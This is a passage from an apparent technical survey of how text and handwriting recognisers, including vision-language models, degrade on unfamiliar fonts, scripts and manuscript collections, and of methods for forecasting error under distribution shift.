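The explanation is well supported where the training fonts are known. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every recogniser made fewer errors on new fonts after training on more fonts. *MIXAR* (2026) describes a language model that processes all its text as pixels and was pretrained on only one font. The model had difficulty with two new fonts, and the paper suggests that this was because it was pretrained on a single font.

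Whole writing systems show a similar pattern. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested text recognition in more than 100 scripts and found that accuracy broadly follows how well pretraining covers each script. Even the strongest models could not handle more than thirty scripts. On unfamiliar scripts, models produced either random characters or characters from a similar script they had learned. Because an unfamiliar script usually comes with a less familiar language, these results are weaker evidence about fonts.

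For large vision-language models, the evidence on fonts is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that most models answered questions about scientific papers better from images of the real pages than from text, and they credit the many documents in the models' training data. But their appendix also gives results for the same papers rendered as plain synthetic images:

| Model | Text | Real pages | Synthetic images |
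|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 75.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 65.8% | 64.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1% | 55.3% | 46.3% |

For GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the synthetic images gave most of the same improvement, so a natural appearance can explain only a small part of it. For InternVL3-8B, a natural appearance may explain all of the improvement.

Common fonts can also give very different results. *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on reading numbers in clear images. The model got 97.2% right in Arial and 70.4% in DejaVu Sans. Both fonts are widely used, so rarity is unlikely to explain the 27-point difference.

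None of these studies computed a KL divergence between training and test fonts. They measured accuracy, consistency or transcription errors, and treated a font as unfamiliar because of how it looks or how badly models did on it. It is circular to call a font unfamiliar because models did badly on it and then explain the bad results by its unfamiliarity.

Computing the divergence directly from the images wouldn't show how it relates to decoding error either. If neither Courier nor Brush Script occurred in training, the divergence would be infinite for both, although Brush Script is much harder for models to read. If both did occur, the divergence for each would be at most ln(1/w), where w is the font's share of the training images, but developers rarely publish these shares.

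A better test would train several models on known fonts and vary only one font's share of the training data, keeping letter size and clarity the same. Even then, the results might not carry over to real handwriting, because each letter in a handwriting font usually looks the same every time it appears.

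## Unfamiliar handwriting

Real handwriting can be ambiguous even to the best possible reader, unlike text in a clean font. A new collection of manuscripts usually differs in language, spelling and subject as well as handwriting, so the distributions of images and texts shift together.

The largest study of this problem concluded that differences between the texts matter more than differences between the images. Later work and the study's own detailed results suggest that image differences matter more than this conclusion implies.

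### How a recogniser reads a line

Most handwriting recognisers read one line at a time. Their visual encoder produces one set of features for each narrow vertical strip of the image. These strips are hard to match to letters, because a wide "m" may cover six strips and an "i" only one, and the training data gives the text of each line without marking where the letters begin.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by labelling every strip with a character or a blank. It then merges repeated labels and removes the blanks, so "n n – o o – o – n n" becomes "noon". The blank before the third o keeps it from merging with the first two. Many different labellings give the same text, and training adds up their probabilities.

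An autoregressive decoder instead writes one character at a time, and each choice depends on the image x and on everything the decoder has written so far:

M(t | x) = M(t₁ | x) · M(t₂ | t₁, x) · M(t₃ | t₁, t₂, x) · …

*Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) points out that a decoder that conditions on all its previous outputs can learn language. After "noo", for example, such a decoder already gives "n" a high probability. CTC chooses the label of each strip without using the labels it has chosen for the others.

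The difference is one of degree, because the network behind CTC sees neighbouring strips and can also learn common letter sequences. *A Study on Effects of Implicit and Explicit Language Model Information* (2020) concludes that a CTC recogniser had learned a weak language model from its training lines, weak because about a million lines contained only 44,000 different texts. Developers also often add a separate language model to CTC, as *Revisiting N-Gram Models* (2024) describes. They can replace that model when the language changes, which is much harder when the decoder itself has learned the language.

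In the noisy-channel account, an autoregressive decoder has a stronger prior. This prior helps it read smudged letters when the new text resembles the training text, but otherwise the decoder may replace correct but unfamiliar words with familiar ones.

### Eight recognisers and seven collections

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, trained eight recognisers on each of seven collections and tested them on the other six. This gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 out-of-distribution cases in five languages.

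| Collection | Language | Period | Writers | Training lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | English | 1999 | 657 | 6,400 |
| RIMES | French | 2011 | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| Bentham | English | 18th–19th century | 1 | 9,100 |
| George Washington | English | 1755 | 1 | 325 |
| Saint Gall | Latin | 9th–12th century | 1 | 1,400 |
| Rodrigo | Spanish | 1545 | 1 | 20,000 |
| ICFHR 2016 | German | 15th–19th century | unknown | 8,200 |

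Of the eight recognisers, VAN had the lowest average character error rate (CER) on unfamiliar collections, at 37.4%, compared with 6.7% on new pages from its training collection. The other seven averaged between 38.5% and 53.9% on unfamiliar collections. The German records were by far the hardest, and no recogniser trained on another collection had a CER below 75% on them.

Even these averages understate the typical error, because they use only the best training collection for each test collection. Over all 42 pairs of training and test collections, VAN's average CER was about 62%.

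The four CTC recognisers averaged 40.4% error, and the four with autoregressive decoders averaged 48.7%. If reliance on learned language causes this gap, the gap should be larger when the test collection is in a different language from the training collection, and it is. After training on IAM, the autoregressive recognisers were on average 3 points worse than the CTC ones on the two other English collections and 8 points worse on the four collections in other languages. After training on Bentham, the gaps were 4 and 14 points.

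Larger models did no better. VAN has 2.7 million parameters, while the largest recogniser has 90 million and averaged 51.8%.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also trained the recognisers on Wikipedia text in about 4,000 handwriting-style fonts. Compared with training on another real collection, this lowered the average CER by about 6 points even when the text was in the wrong language. The reduction reached 11 points when the text was in the right language.

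The font experiment isolates the effect of language better than any other in the study, because the fonts stay the same and only the text changes. Using the best wrong language instead of the right one made the CTC recognisers 1 to 5 points worse on average, and three of the four autoregressive ones 5 to 9 points worse. The fourth did slightly better with the wrong language, possibly because its training was unstable.

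### Measuring images and texts separately

To find out what drives the errors, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza measured how far apart the collections are in two ways.

For the images, they trained an autoencoder on each collection. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 512) and then rebuilds it. The visual divergence of another collection is the average squared pixel error when the autoencoder rebuilds that collection's images.

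For the texts, they counted n-grams, which are sequences of n characters. "Noon" contains the 2-grams "no", "oo" and "on". The textual divergence is the KL divergence between the n-gram frequencies of the two collections, averaged over lengths from 1 to 5:

textual divergence = ⅕ Σₙ D( training n-grams ‖ test n-grams )

They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that account for the correlations among many measured ones. The analysis included both divergences, the error rates, model size and how well each recogniser's confidence matched its accuracy. A measurement's loading on a factor works like a correlation between the two.

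| Measurement | Textual factor | Visual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Textual divergence from the test collection | 0.92 | |
| Textual divergence from general text in a known language | 0.84 | |
| Autoencoder error on the test collection | | 0.92 |
| Autoencoder error on the training collection | | 0.80 |
| Error rate on the test collection | 0.62 | −0.3 |

Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation in the error rate associated with each factor, 38% for the textual factor and 9% for the visual one. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza conclude that textual divergence is the most significant factor, followed by visual divergence.

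The loading for the visual result is negative, so by this measure recognisers made slightly fewer errors when the images differed more. The paper instead describes the result as a modest loss of accuracy.

Visual divergence may be a poor predictor of decoding error. Pairs of collections with low visual divergence tend to have similar stroke density. ICFHR 2016 and Bentham are one such pair, yet VAN got 68% of the characters in Bentham wrong after training on ICFHR 2016. An autoencoder can copy strokes without identifying the letters they form, so it can reconstruct writing that a recogniser can't read.

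### What the KL divergence compares

The textual divergence compares only transcriptions, so it resembles the divergence in the bound for a wrong prior over texts. But that bound assumes the recogniser models the handwriting perfectly, and it applies to whole texts, not to sequences of up to five characters. The 0.62 loading is therefore evidence of a correlation and does not test the bound.

The divergence is also taken in the reverse direction from the one in the bounds, so letters that appear only in the test have little effect on it. For example, "w" makes up about 2% of English letters but doesn't occur in classical Latin. A recogniser trained on Latin and tested on English will get every "w" wrong because it has never seen the letter. The missing "w" makes D(test ‖ training) infinite but adds only about 0.02 nats to D(training ‖ test).

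D(training ‖ test) is infinite if any n-gram in the training text is missing from the test text. This is almost certain for five-letter sequences when one collection has only a few hundred lines. Any finite value therefore depends on how the calculation treats missing n-grams. The two directions of the divergence may still rank most pairs of collections similarly, but the study doesn't check this.

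### Language or collection?

Every language except English has only one collection, with its own period, letter shapes, number of writers and amount of training data. A recogniser that fails on the Spanish manuscript may do so because of the language, the handwriting from 1545, or both. The 336 cases also provide less information than 336 independent cases would, because they come from only 42 pairs of collections, and the textual divergence of a pair is the same for all eight recognisers.

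Some comparisons within the study separate language from handwriting better than the factor analysis does:

- Four of the eight recognisers read IAM better after training on RIMES than after training on Bentham, although RIMES is French and Bentham is English like IAM. RIMES and IAM are both modern and have hundreds of writers.
- One CTC recogniser, CRNN, had a CER of 34.9% on IAM after training on Bentham, but only 19.5% after training on French text in handwriting-style fonts. The fonts supplied more varied letter shapes, and probably more training lines too.
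- The language of the font text mattered a lot for some collections and hardly at all for others. CRNN's CER on IAM was 11.9% with English text and about 20% with the other languages. On the German records it was 77.6% with German text and between 78.1% and 79.4% with the others.

In later work, too, training on text in the right language was not enough for recognisers to read real handwriting accurately. In *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies*, Garrido-Munoz, Panariello and colleagues (2026) trained six recognisers on 25 million font-based samples per language. The recognisers' average CER on real handwriting was between 35% and 42%, compared with 4–5% after training on real lines from the same collections.

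Garrido-Munoz and colleagues then recorded how a model's weights changed when they adapted it from fonts to real handwriting in one language, and added the same change to a model for another language. The best combinations of these changes lowered the average CER by 4 to 8 points. The changes also helped with languages that weren't used to calculate them, so part of what the models had learned about real handwriting was not specific to one language.

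They also tried several ways to weight the source languages. N-gram KL divergence worked, but on average it did slightly worse than measuring how many n-grams two languages share.

Pathirage, Imbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRA-HTR*, redraw the training lines in the visual style of the new collection without changing the texts. Their method had an average CER 13.5 points lower than an earlier method that redraws images less faithfully. Since the training texts stayed the same, this improvement must have come from better images. Correcting the output with a large language model lowered the CER by only another 2.2 points.

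A change of language therefore raises the error rate, typically by a few points in the controlled font experiment and by more for autoregressive decoders, but it explains only part of the gap between 6.7% and 37.4%. Some of the effect that the factor analysis attributes to the texts probably comes from the handwriting, because the two change together and the autoencoder measures letter shapes poorly.

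### Estimating the error in advance

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also tried to estimate the CER on a new collection from measurements that don't require transcriptions of it, and their estimates were off by 10.9 points on average. The text calls this number a mean absolute error, but a figure caption labels it a mean squared error. Always guessing VAN's overall average of 62% would be about 19 points off for VAN, so the measurements carry useful information.

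The paper's abstract and text conflict on the accuracy of the estimates. In the abstract, 70% of them are within 10 points of the true CER, but in the text, the total reaches about 70% only if errors of 10 to 15 points are included. Either way, a library that gets an estimate of 30% couldn't tell whether the real figure is 20% or 40%.

### Current models on old and modern hands

General-purpose vision-language models now read modern handwriting about as well as specialised recognisers trained for it. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, tested 16 systems on 453 images from 17 datasets in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest CER on handwriting, at 28.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 31.2%. These averages hide a huge range:

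| Collection | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (modern English) | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| RIMES (modern French letters) | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| HORAE (medieval Latin prayer books) | 7.4% | 11.7% | 52.6% |
| ScribbleLens (Dutch ship journals, 16th–18th century) | 49.7% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| READ-2016 (German records, 1470–1805) | 56.3% | 48.8% | 72.8% |

READ-2016 is the same collection as ICFHR 2016, which was also the hardest for the eight recognisers. The German language is unlikely to be the main obstacle for Gemini, which had a CER of only 5.7% on printed 19th-century German newspapers. However, that figure comes from three images, and the older records also use different spelling.

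The results for medieval Latin are surprisingly good for such old handwriting. Prayer books, unlike ships' journals, repeat well-known psalms and prayers, so a model may be able to fill in words it can't read.

Error rates on IAM and RIMES may be low partly because the models saw the pages or their transcriptions in training, since researchers have used both collections for about two decades. Most other collections in the table consist of whole pages, where reading the lines in the wrong order can also raise the error rate.

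### People and models make different mistakes

*WILDHANDBENCH* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with people on 500 difficult documents, including medical records, letters and calligraphy. Two thirds are in simplified Chinese and most of the rest are in English. The people had to read each document in a single pass without looking anything up.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many errors came from expectations about language. They used a separate language model to compare each wrong passage with the correct one, and counted the error as prior-driven if the wrong passage was more probable. They also counted every passage that a model had added with no counterpart in the document.

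| | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, edit distance (lower is better) | 30.1% | 24.3% |
| Tables, similarity score | 74.8% | 60.4% |
| Formulas, similarity score | 86.6% | 79.4% |
| Overall score | 77.1% | 71.9% |
| Prior-driven share of errors, plain text | 67% | 71% |
| Prior-driven share of errors, tables | 34% | 67% |
| Prior-driven share of errors, formulas | 46% | 95% |
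| Prior-driven share of errors, overall | 49% | 78% |

People did better overall, but three models beat them on plain text. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that between 63% and 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of people's, but this difference comes almost entirely from tables and formulas. On plain text, 67% of people's errors were prior-driven, and eight of the 18 models had a lower share. The formula figures are also hard to interpret, because a harmless difference in formatting can count as a prior-driven error.

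The individual examples are more convincing. In one medical note, the diagnosis was acute inflammation of the abdominal lymph nodes, the bowel and the end of the small intestine. Gemini got the small intestine right but replaced the other two with inflamed pouches in the colon and colonic polyps. Where the note said to continue taking the medicine, Gemini named two drugs and gave a dose for one. The human reader put question marks where the writing was illegible.

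Another document contained a copy of a famous poem with two characters in an unusual order. Gemini put them back in the standard order. GPT-4 made the same kind of error with rare ciphers when it produced famous quotations instead of the actual message.

Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, looked for such corrections directly. Their benchmark has 77,572 images of English text, Chinese text and mathematics, some from students' schoolwork. The transcriptions keep every visible mistake, so a model that corrects a student's spelling or arithmetic loses points. Guo and colleagues found that models repaired mistakes, inserted plausible intermediate steps and left out symbols that were hard to read. They give examples but don't count how often each kind of error occurs.

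Of the 13 systems Guo and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest CER on both English (16.0%) and Chinese (10.4%) text. GPT-4o had a CER of 20.1% on English and 43.9% on Chinese. These are older models, and there is no human baseline. Guo and colleagues removed public samples that were easy for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary handwriting.

That selection doesn't seem to explain all of the difficulty. Most of the English samples are lines from IAM, and 11,344 of IAM's roughly 13,000 lines remain. Qwen3-VL-8B had a CER of 16.4% on the English samples, but 4.8% on the IAM paragraphs in METATR. A single line gives a model less context than a paragraph, which may explain some of the difference. METATR also ignored capitalisation and used only ten paragraphs.

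### Learning a writer's hand from a few lines

A person who struggles to read a stranger's handwriting often improves after a page, once they have learned from a few words how the writer forms each letter. Simon, Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning*, built a recogniser that adapts in a similar way without changing its weights. It receives up to nine lines by the same writer with their transcriptions, followed by the line to read.

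The main difficulty is making the model use the examples instead of the letter shapes it has memorised. Simon and colleagues therefore number the characters in order of first appearance in the example transcriptions. If "a" is the fourth new character, the correct output for every "a" is "character 4". The numbering changes with every set of examples, so the model can only find the answer by matching shapes. If a character doesn't occur in the examples, the model has to label it as missing.

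This recogniser has 8 million parameters. Simon and colleagues combined it with an ordinary recogniser of the same design and, for each character, used the prediction of the more confident model.

| Example lines | CER on IAM | CER on RIMES |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary recogniser alone) | 4.22% | 2.91% |
| 1 | 4.20% | 2.83% |
| 3 | 4.00% | 2.47% |
| 9 | 3.92% | 2.34% |

The examples helped with ambiguous shapes. The ordinary recogniser read "does" as "cloes" and "blood" as "6food", while the recogniser given examples got both right. But the examples didn't help with some writers, and with only one example line, the share of wrong words rose on both collections.

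Other methods adjust some of the model's weights for each writer. The error rates reported for one of them, MetaWriter, are lower, at 3.32% on IAM and 2.13% on RIMES, but Simon and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce these results.

The gains are small partly because the ordinary recogniser already reads new writers well. None of the writers in IAM's test lines appear in its training lines, yet the CER is only 4.2%. A new writer's handwriting alone therefore causes few errors if the training data covers hundreds of writers from the same period and the texts are similar.

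Someone has to transcribe a few lines by each writer first, which is modest work for a long diary but not for a box of letters from a hundred people. Simon and colleagues also trained and tested within the same collection each time, so it's unclear how much nine lines would help a recogniser trained on IAM to read the German records.

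## Predicting decoding error from measured divergence

If a library has scanned a new box of letters but has no transcriptions, any forecast of how accurately a model will read them has to start from the unlabelled scans and the model. For handwriting, the regression by Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza missed the true character error rate by about 11 points on average. Researchers have since proposed other ways to measure a shift and its effects, and have tested them mostly on typos, photographs and tabular data. All of these methods need assumptions that unlabelled inputs can't confirm.

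### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Calculating KL divergence requires the ratio Q/P, but in practice nobody knows Q or P. A program can estimate them for letters and short sequences by counting, but there are more than 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters, so a test passage of that length will almost never occur in the training sample. Simple counting then gives an infinite divergence even if both samples come from the same source. Counting works even less well for scans, because no two are identical.

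Large divergences are also hard to tell apart. If one training document in a billion uses an encoding, a sample of a million would probably contain none, just as it would if the encoding were absent.

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability p of being test data, then p/(1 − p) estimates Q/P. With an unseen cipher, a good classifier gives every input a probability near 0 or 1, so the estimate mostly reflects how extreme those probabilities are. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, call estimating this ratio "notoriously difficult" and try to avoid it.

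The model's log loss on the inputs is easy to compute, but computing D(Q‖M) from it requires subtracting the entropy of Q, which is unknown. Suppose a model treats all ciphertext as random letters, so its log loss is ln 26, or 3.26 nats per letter. If the messages are random letters, the divergence is zero. If they are English in a fixed shift cipher, their entropy is about 1.0 nats per letter, so the divergence is about 2.2.

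A fixed one-to-one cipher doesn't change the entropy of a text, so someone who knows what kind of text to expect could correct for that entropy. This correction doesn't work for handwriting, where images of the same text vary. Even where it works, it gives only the divergence between inputs, which doesn't determine the decoding error.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that lower perplexity can coincide with worse accuracy even in an easier case, where the correct answers are known and perplexity measures how probable the model finds them.

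Their proof uses the task of copying a string of bits. Suppose a model correctly copies some string however far it is extended, and gives each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. An earlier theorem covers transformers with most of the usual ways of representing position. It says that changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

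1. Flip one bit in a very long string that the model copies correctly.
2. The output probabilities barely change, so the model still writes the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
3. Only one term in the average log loss is large, and its effect shrinks as the string gets longer.

The perplexity of the failed copy therefore approaches that of the successful one. For example, if the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, the log loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over 10,000 bits.

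The copy fails under exact match, but its share of wrong bits also approaches zero. The proof should therefore concern someone decoding account numbers, where one wrong digit matters, more than someone measuring character error rate.

Perplexity also depends on a model's confidence, so choosing by perplexity can select the less accurate model even when answers are short. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has an average log loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has an average log loss of 0.69 nats, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

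Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity predicted accuracy well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the saved version with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

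The reversal may not be typical, because it was seen in one small model on a task known to be hard for transformers. But it happened under a change of distribution, when a forecast is most needed.

### Mutual information in multimodal models

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called effective mutual information for models that accept both images and text. Mutual information here is how much can be learned about a question from the response. The measure takes this amount for the model's responses and subtracts the same amount for the correct answers. The subtraction adjusts for the subject, since medical answers, for example, may use a narrower vocabulary than general ones.

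They then bound how much this quantity can fall between the training distribution and a shifted one. If only the frequencies of images and questions change, and not the relationships between them or the right answers, the bound is

loss ≤ H · ( √JS(images) + √JS(questions) ) + 8Δ^¼

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their even mixture. It never exceeds ln 2, even when the test inputs never occur in training. H is the largest combined entropy of the correct answer and the model's answer to any one question. Δ measures how far the overall distribution of the model's answers is from that of the correct answers, on both datasets.

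The last term makes the bound very loose, since it is 0.8 nats even when Δ is 0.0001. The bound's practical value depends on whether it rises and falls with the actual loss. Oh and colleagues tested this with four versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, under 61 shifts. In 34 shifts, they blurred or frosted the images, added typos or replaced words. In the other 27, they used less familiar images, translated the questions, or both.

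The correlation between the bound and the measured loss was 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones, so the bound accounts for about 56% and 32% of the variation in the loss.

These figures overstate what a forecaster could achieve, because calculating Δ requires reference answers. Without that term, the correlation was weaker but still moderate. The loss is also measured in mutual information, not errors, though effective mutual information agreed fairly well with how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to the reference (rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.79).

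### Unusual activity inside the model

A text can be rare without being hard for a particular model. Suresh and colleagues therefore measure how unusual the model's internal activations are. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary. An unusual input tends to require more features, or features that rarely occur, and the autoencoder may still rebuild its activations badly. The energy score combines these signs:

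F = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln( (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ )

x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and s is the median reconstruction error on the training data. Feature i has strength zᵢ and is active in a fraction pᵢ of the training examples, and rarer features add more to the score. The method requires access to the model's activations but doesn't require correct answers.

For the small model trained on typo-free children's stories, the average score was 528 on clean stories, 569 on stories with typos in half the words, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. The score also separated clean stories from stories with typos better than common alternatives did. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

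| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance (from typical activations) | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Predicting how much a shift will reduce accuracy is a separate problem from detecting it. Suresh and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 8B activates more features and answers fewer exam questions correctly as typos increase, but they don't use the score to forecast accuracy on a new kind of input. Converting the score into a forecast is unlikely to be simple. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points of accuracy when 5% of words had typos and only another 6 when 75% did, while the number of active features in Llama rose almost in a straight line with the share of typos.

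Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the unusual activations by training Llama so that its features for passages transcribed by speech recognition software resembled those for the clean originals. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with the shift, and the experiment is weak evidence that the unusual features caused the errors.

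### A critic that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for a cautious upper limit on the error. Their method, DIS², trains a second classifier, called the critic. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on training inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on the unlabelled test inputs. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

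test error ≤ training error + disagreement on test inputs − disagreement on training inputs

The two sides of the bound would be equal if the critic always gave the right answer. The bound therefore holds whenever the critic's disagreement with the classifier rises from training to test by at least as much as the classifier's true error. Rosenfeld and Garg argue this is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier, while nobody chose the right answers to make the classifier fail. They limit the critic to linear functions of the network's features or output scores, since a critic that could compute anything would disagree with every test answer.

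The table compares DIS² with predictions based on the classifier's confidence, on 11 image datasets. The "average miss" column gives the mean difference between predicted and true accuracy. The other columns show how often the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average miss | Prediction held | Prediction held, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
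| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| DIS², all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| DIS², output scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| DIS², output scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

The confidence-based forecasts were closer to the true error on average, but they usually underestimated it, and by more as it rose. DIS² was far less likely to underestimate the error but often greatly overestimated it, partly because of small samples. Some shifts had as few as 68 test images, for which the sampling term alone adds at least 18 points to the estimate.

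The last column is for networks trained to give training and test images similar features. This training removes the differences a critic needs to disagree on only the test images, so the bound fails more often. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this failure, given their assumption.

A later method, *ODD* (2025), aims to make the DIS² bounds less pessimistic. In DIS², the critic may disagree with the classifier even on test inputs that resemble training inputs, where the classifier is probably right. ODD makes the critic agree more on those inputs, which gave tighter bounds in tests on artificial two-dimensional data. It would make little difference for an unseen encoding, because the test inputs would not overlap with the training inputs.

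Both methods deal with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. For text, a critic would have to contradict whole strings or single characters. Neither paper tests this.

### Reweighting the training examples

Entropic projection alignment, a method by Amoukou and colleagues, reweights labelled training examples until they resemble the test inputs, then measures the model's error on the reweighted examples. Suppose a recogniser gets 2% of the characters wrong in short lines and 10% in long ones, and 10% of the labelled lines are long. Its average error is 2.8%, assuming each line counts equally. If half the test lines are long, the predicted error after reweighting is 6%.

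Many sets of weights could match the new share of long lines. The method uses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution, which avoids giving a few examples very large weights. Each example's weight is then proportional to exp(ξ · Φ), where Φ is the list of properties to match and ξ is a list of numbers found by minimising a convex function. In the experiments, Φ recorded which of ten ranges contained each input feature and which of ten contained the model's prediction.

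Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on tabular data about people's income, credit and health. When both the inputs and the frequency of each answer changed, the true error rose by 8 to 34 points. Their forecasts were off by 3 to 6 points on average, depending on the size of the rise, while forecasts using weights from a classifier that separates training from test inputs were off by 10 to 25.

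These tests are easier than a new encoding because the training data always contained some examples from the test group, which the method could weight more heavily. Amoukou and colleagues created each shift by splitting a dataset into two groups, then putting 10% of the test group into the training data. If the test averages lie outside the range of the training examples, no weights can match them, and the method uses the nearest averages it can reach. The forecast also assumes that some model could do well on both distributions.

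### What the measurements leave out

Reweighting corrects only for measured properties. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that two kinds of information are missing when the data are text: information outside the text, such as who wrote it, and information in the text that the model's numerical representation has lost.

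They study an estimate that combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the loss on each input. If no relevant information is missing, the estimate is right as long as either part is right. Otherwise its error is at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The user can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ is larger when the measured properties predict the loss poorly, and ν is larger when the weights are more uneven. The other factors describe the missing information. C_Y and C_D are how much it would improve the prediction of the loss and of the weights, and ρ is how closely those two improvements are related. These three can't be measured without labelled test data, so the user has to assume plausible values, for example by leaving out a known property and seeing how much difference it makes.

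Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a well-known set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. They estimated its performance on two altered versions, one with small changes such as new numbers and one with changed logic. The standard estimate was too high for both versions, and the error was larger for the one with changed logic.

Most of the text representations used for reweighting showed almost complete overlap between the original problems and those with changed logic, which implies very little shift. Yet the change in logic was the harder of the two shifts for the standard estimate. A small measured divergence is therefore not enough to show that a model will do well.

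The formula can predict too much error or too little, so its underestimates in these tests are an empirical finding and not a mathematical necessity. But the same kind of omission could plausibly occur in handwriting, where a measure of stroke density and letter frequencies can miss an unfamiliar form of "r".

### Would any method have told the rule from the table?

The rule model and the table model from the earlier shift-cipher example are a hard test for these methods. Both decode the training shifts perfectly, but at a shift of five the table model only copies the ciphertext. Nobody has run these methods on such a pair, so the following comparison is analysis, not an experimental result.

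| Method | Rule model (true error 0%) | Table model (true error 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between inputs | Maximal | Maximal |
| Perplexity of the inputs | Can be equal | Can be equal |
| Perplexity of the correct answers | Low | High |
| Effective mutual information | No loss | No loss |
| Energy score | Unknown | Unknown |
| DIS² with a flexible critic | Error at most 100% | Error at most 100% |
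| Entropic projection alignment | Error of 0% | Error of 0% |

Only the perplexity of the correct answers clearly separates the models, and computing it requires the plaintexts.

Effective mutual information does not detect the failure at all. Each ciphertext stands for exactly one word, so a copy of the ciphertext reveals as much about the input as the correct word would. But the complete bound by Oh and colleagues contains a term, Δ, that would differ, because the table model's answers don't look like English words.

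Entropic projection alignment fails because both models have zero error on every training example, so every weighting gives a forecast of zero. The allowance for omitted variables is also zero, because σ is zero when no training example has any loss. The method by Lin and colleagues assumes that every test input could also occur in training, which isn't true here.

DIS² would give a correct but unhelpful bound for the rule model, because a flexible critic can agree with either model when the stated shift is one or three and contradict it when the shift is five. If the critic had to be one of the 26 decoders that move letters back by a fixed multiple of the stated shift, the bound would be 0% for the rule model and 100% for the table model, apart from the sampling term. But this restriction already assumes most of what the bound is supposed to show.

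The energy score could in principle separate the models, since it depends on how each one processes the input. A model that applies its usual rule to a new shift might show more familiar activity than one with no stored answer. But the new number might also make both look equally unusual. Comparing the versions of ALICE trained on 1,000 and 1,500 keys would be a good test, because only one of them learned to decode new keys.

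When the plaintext is ordinary language, a simpler check is to use a separate language model to detect nonsense in the output. This would reveal the table model's failures without needing the correct plaintexts, though it can miss mistakes that read fluently.

The library can also transcribe a random sample of words from the whole collection. With 100 words, the measured word error rate will be within about 10 points of the true rate 95% of the time, regardless of the distribution shift.
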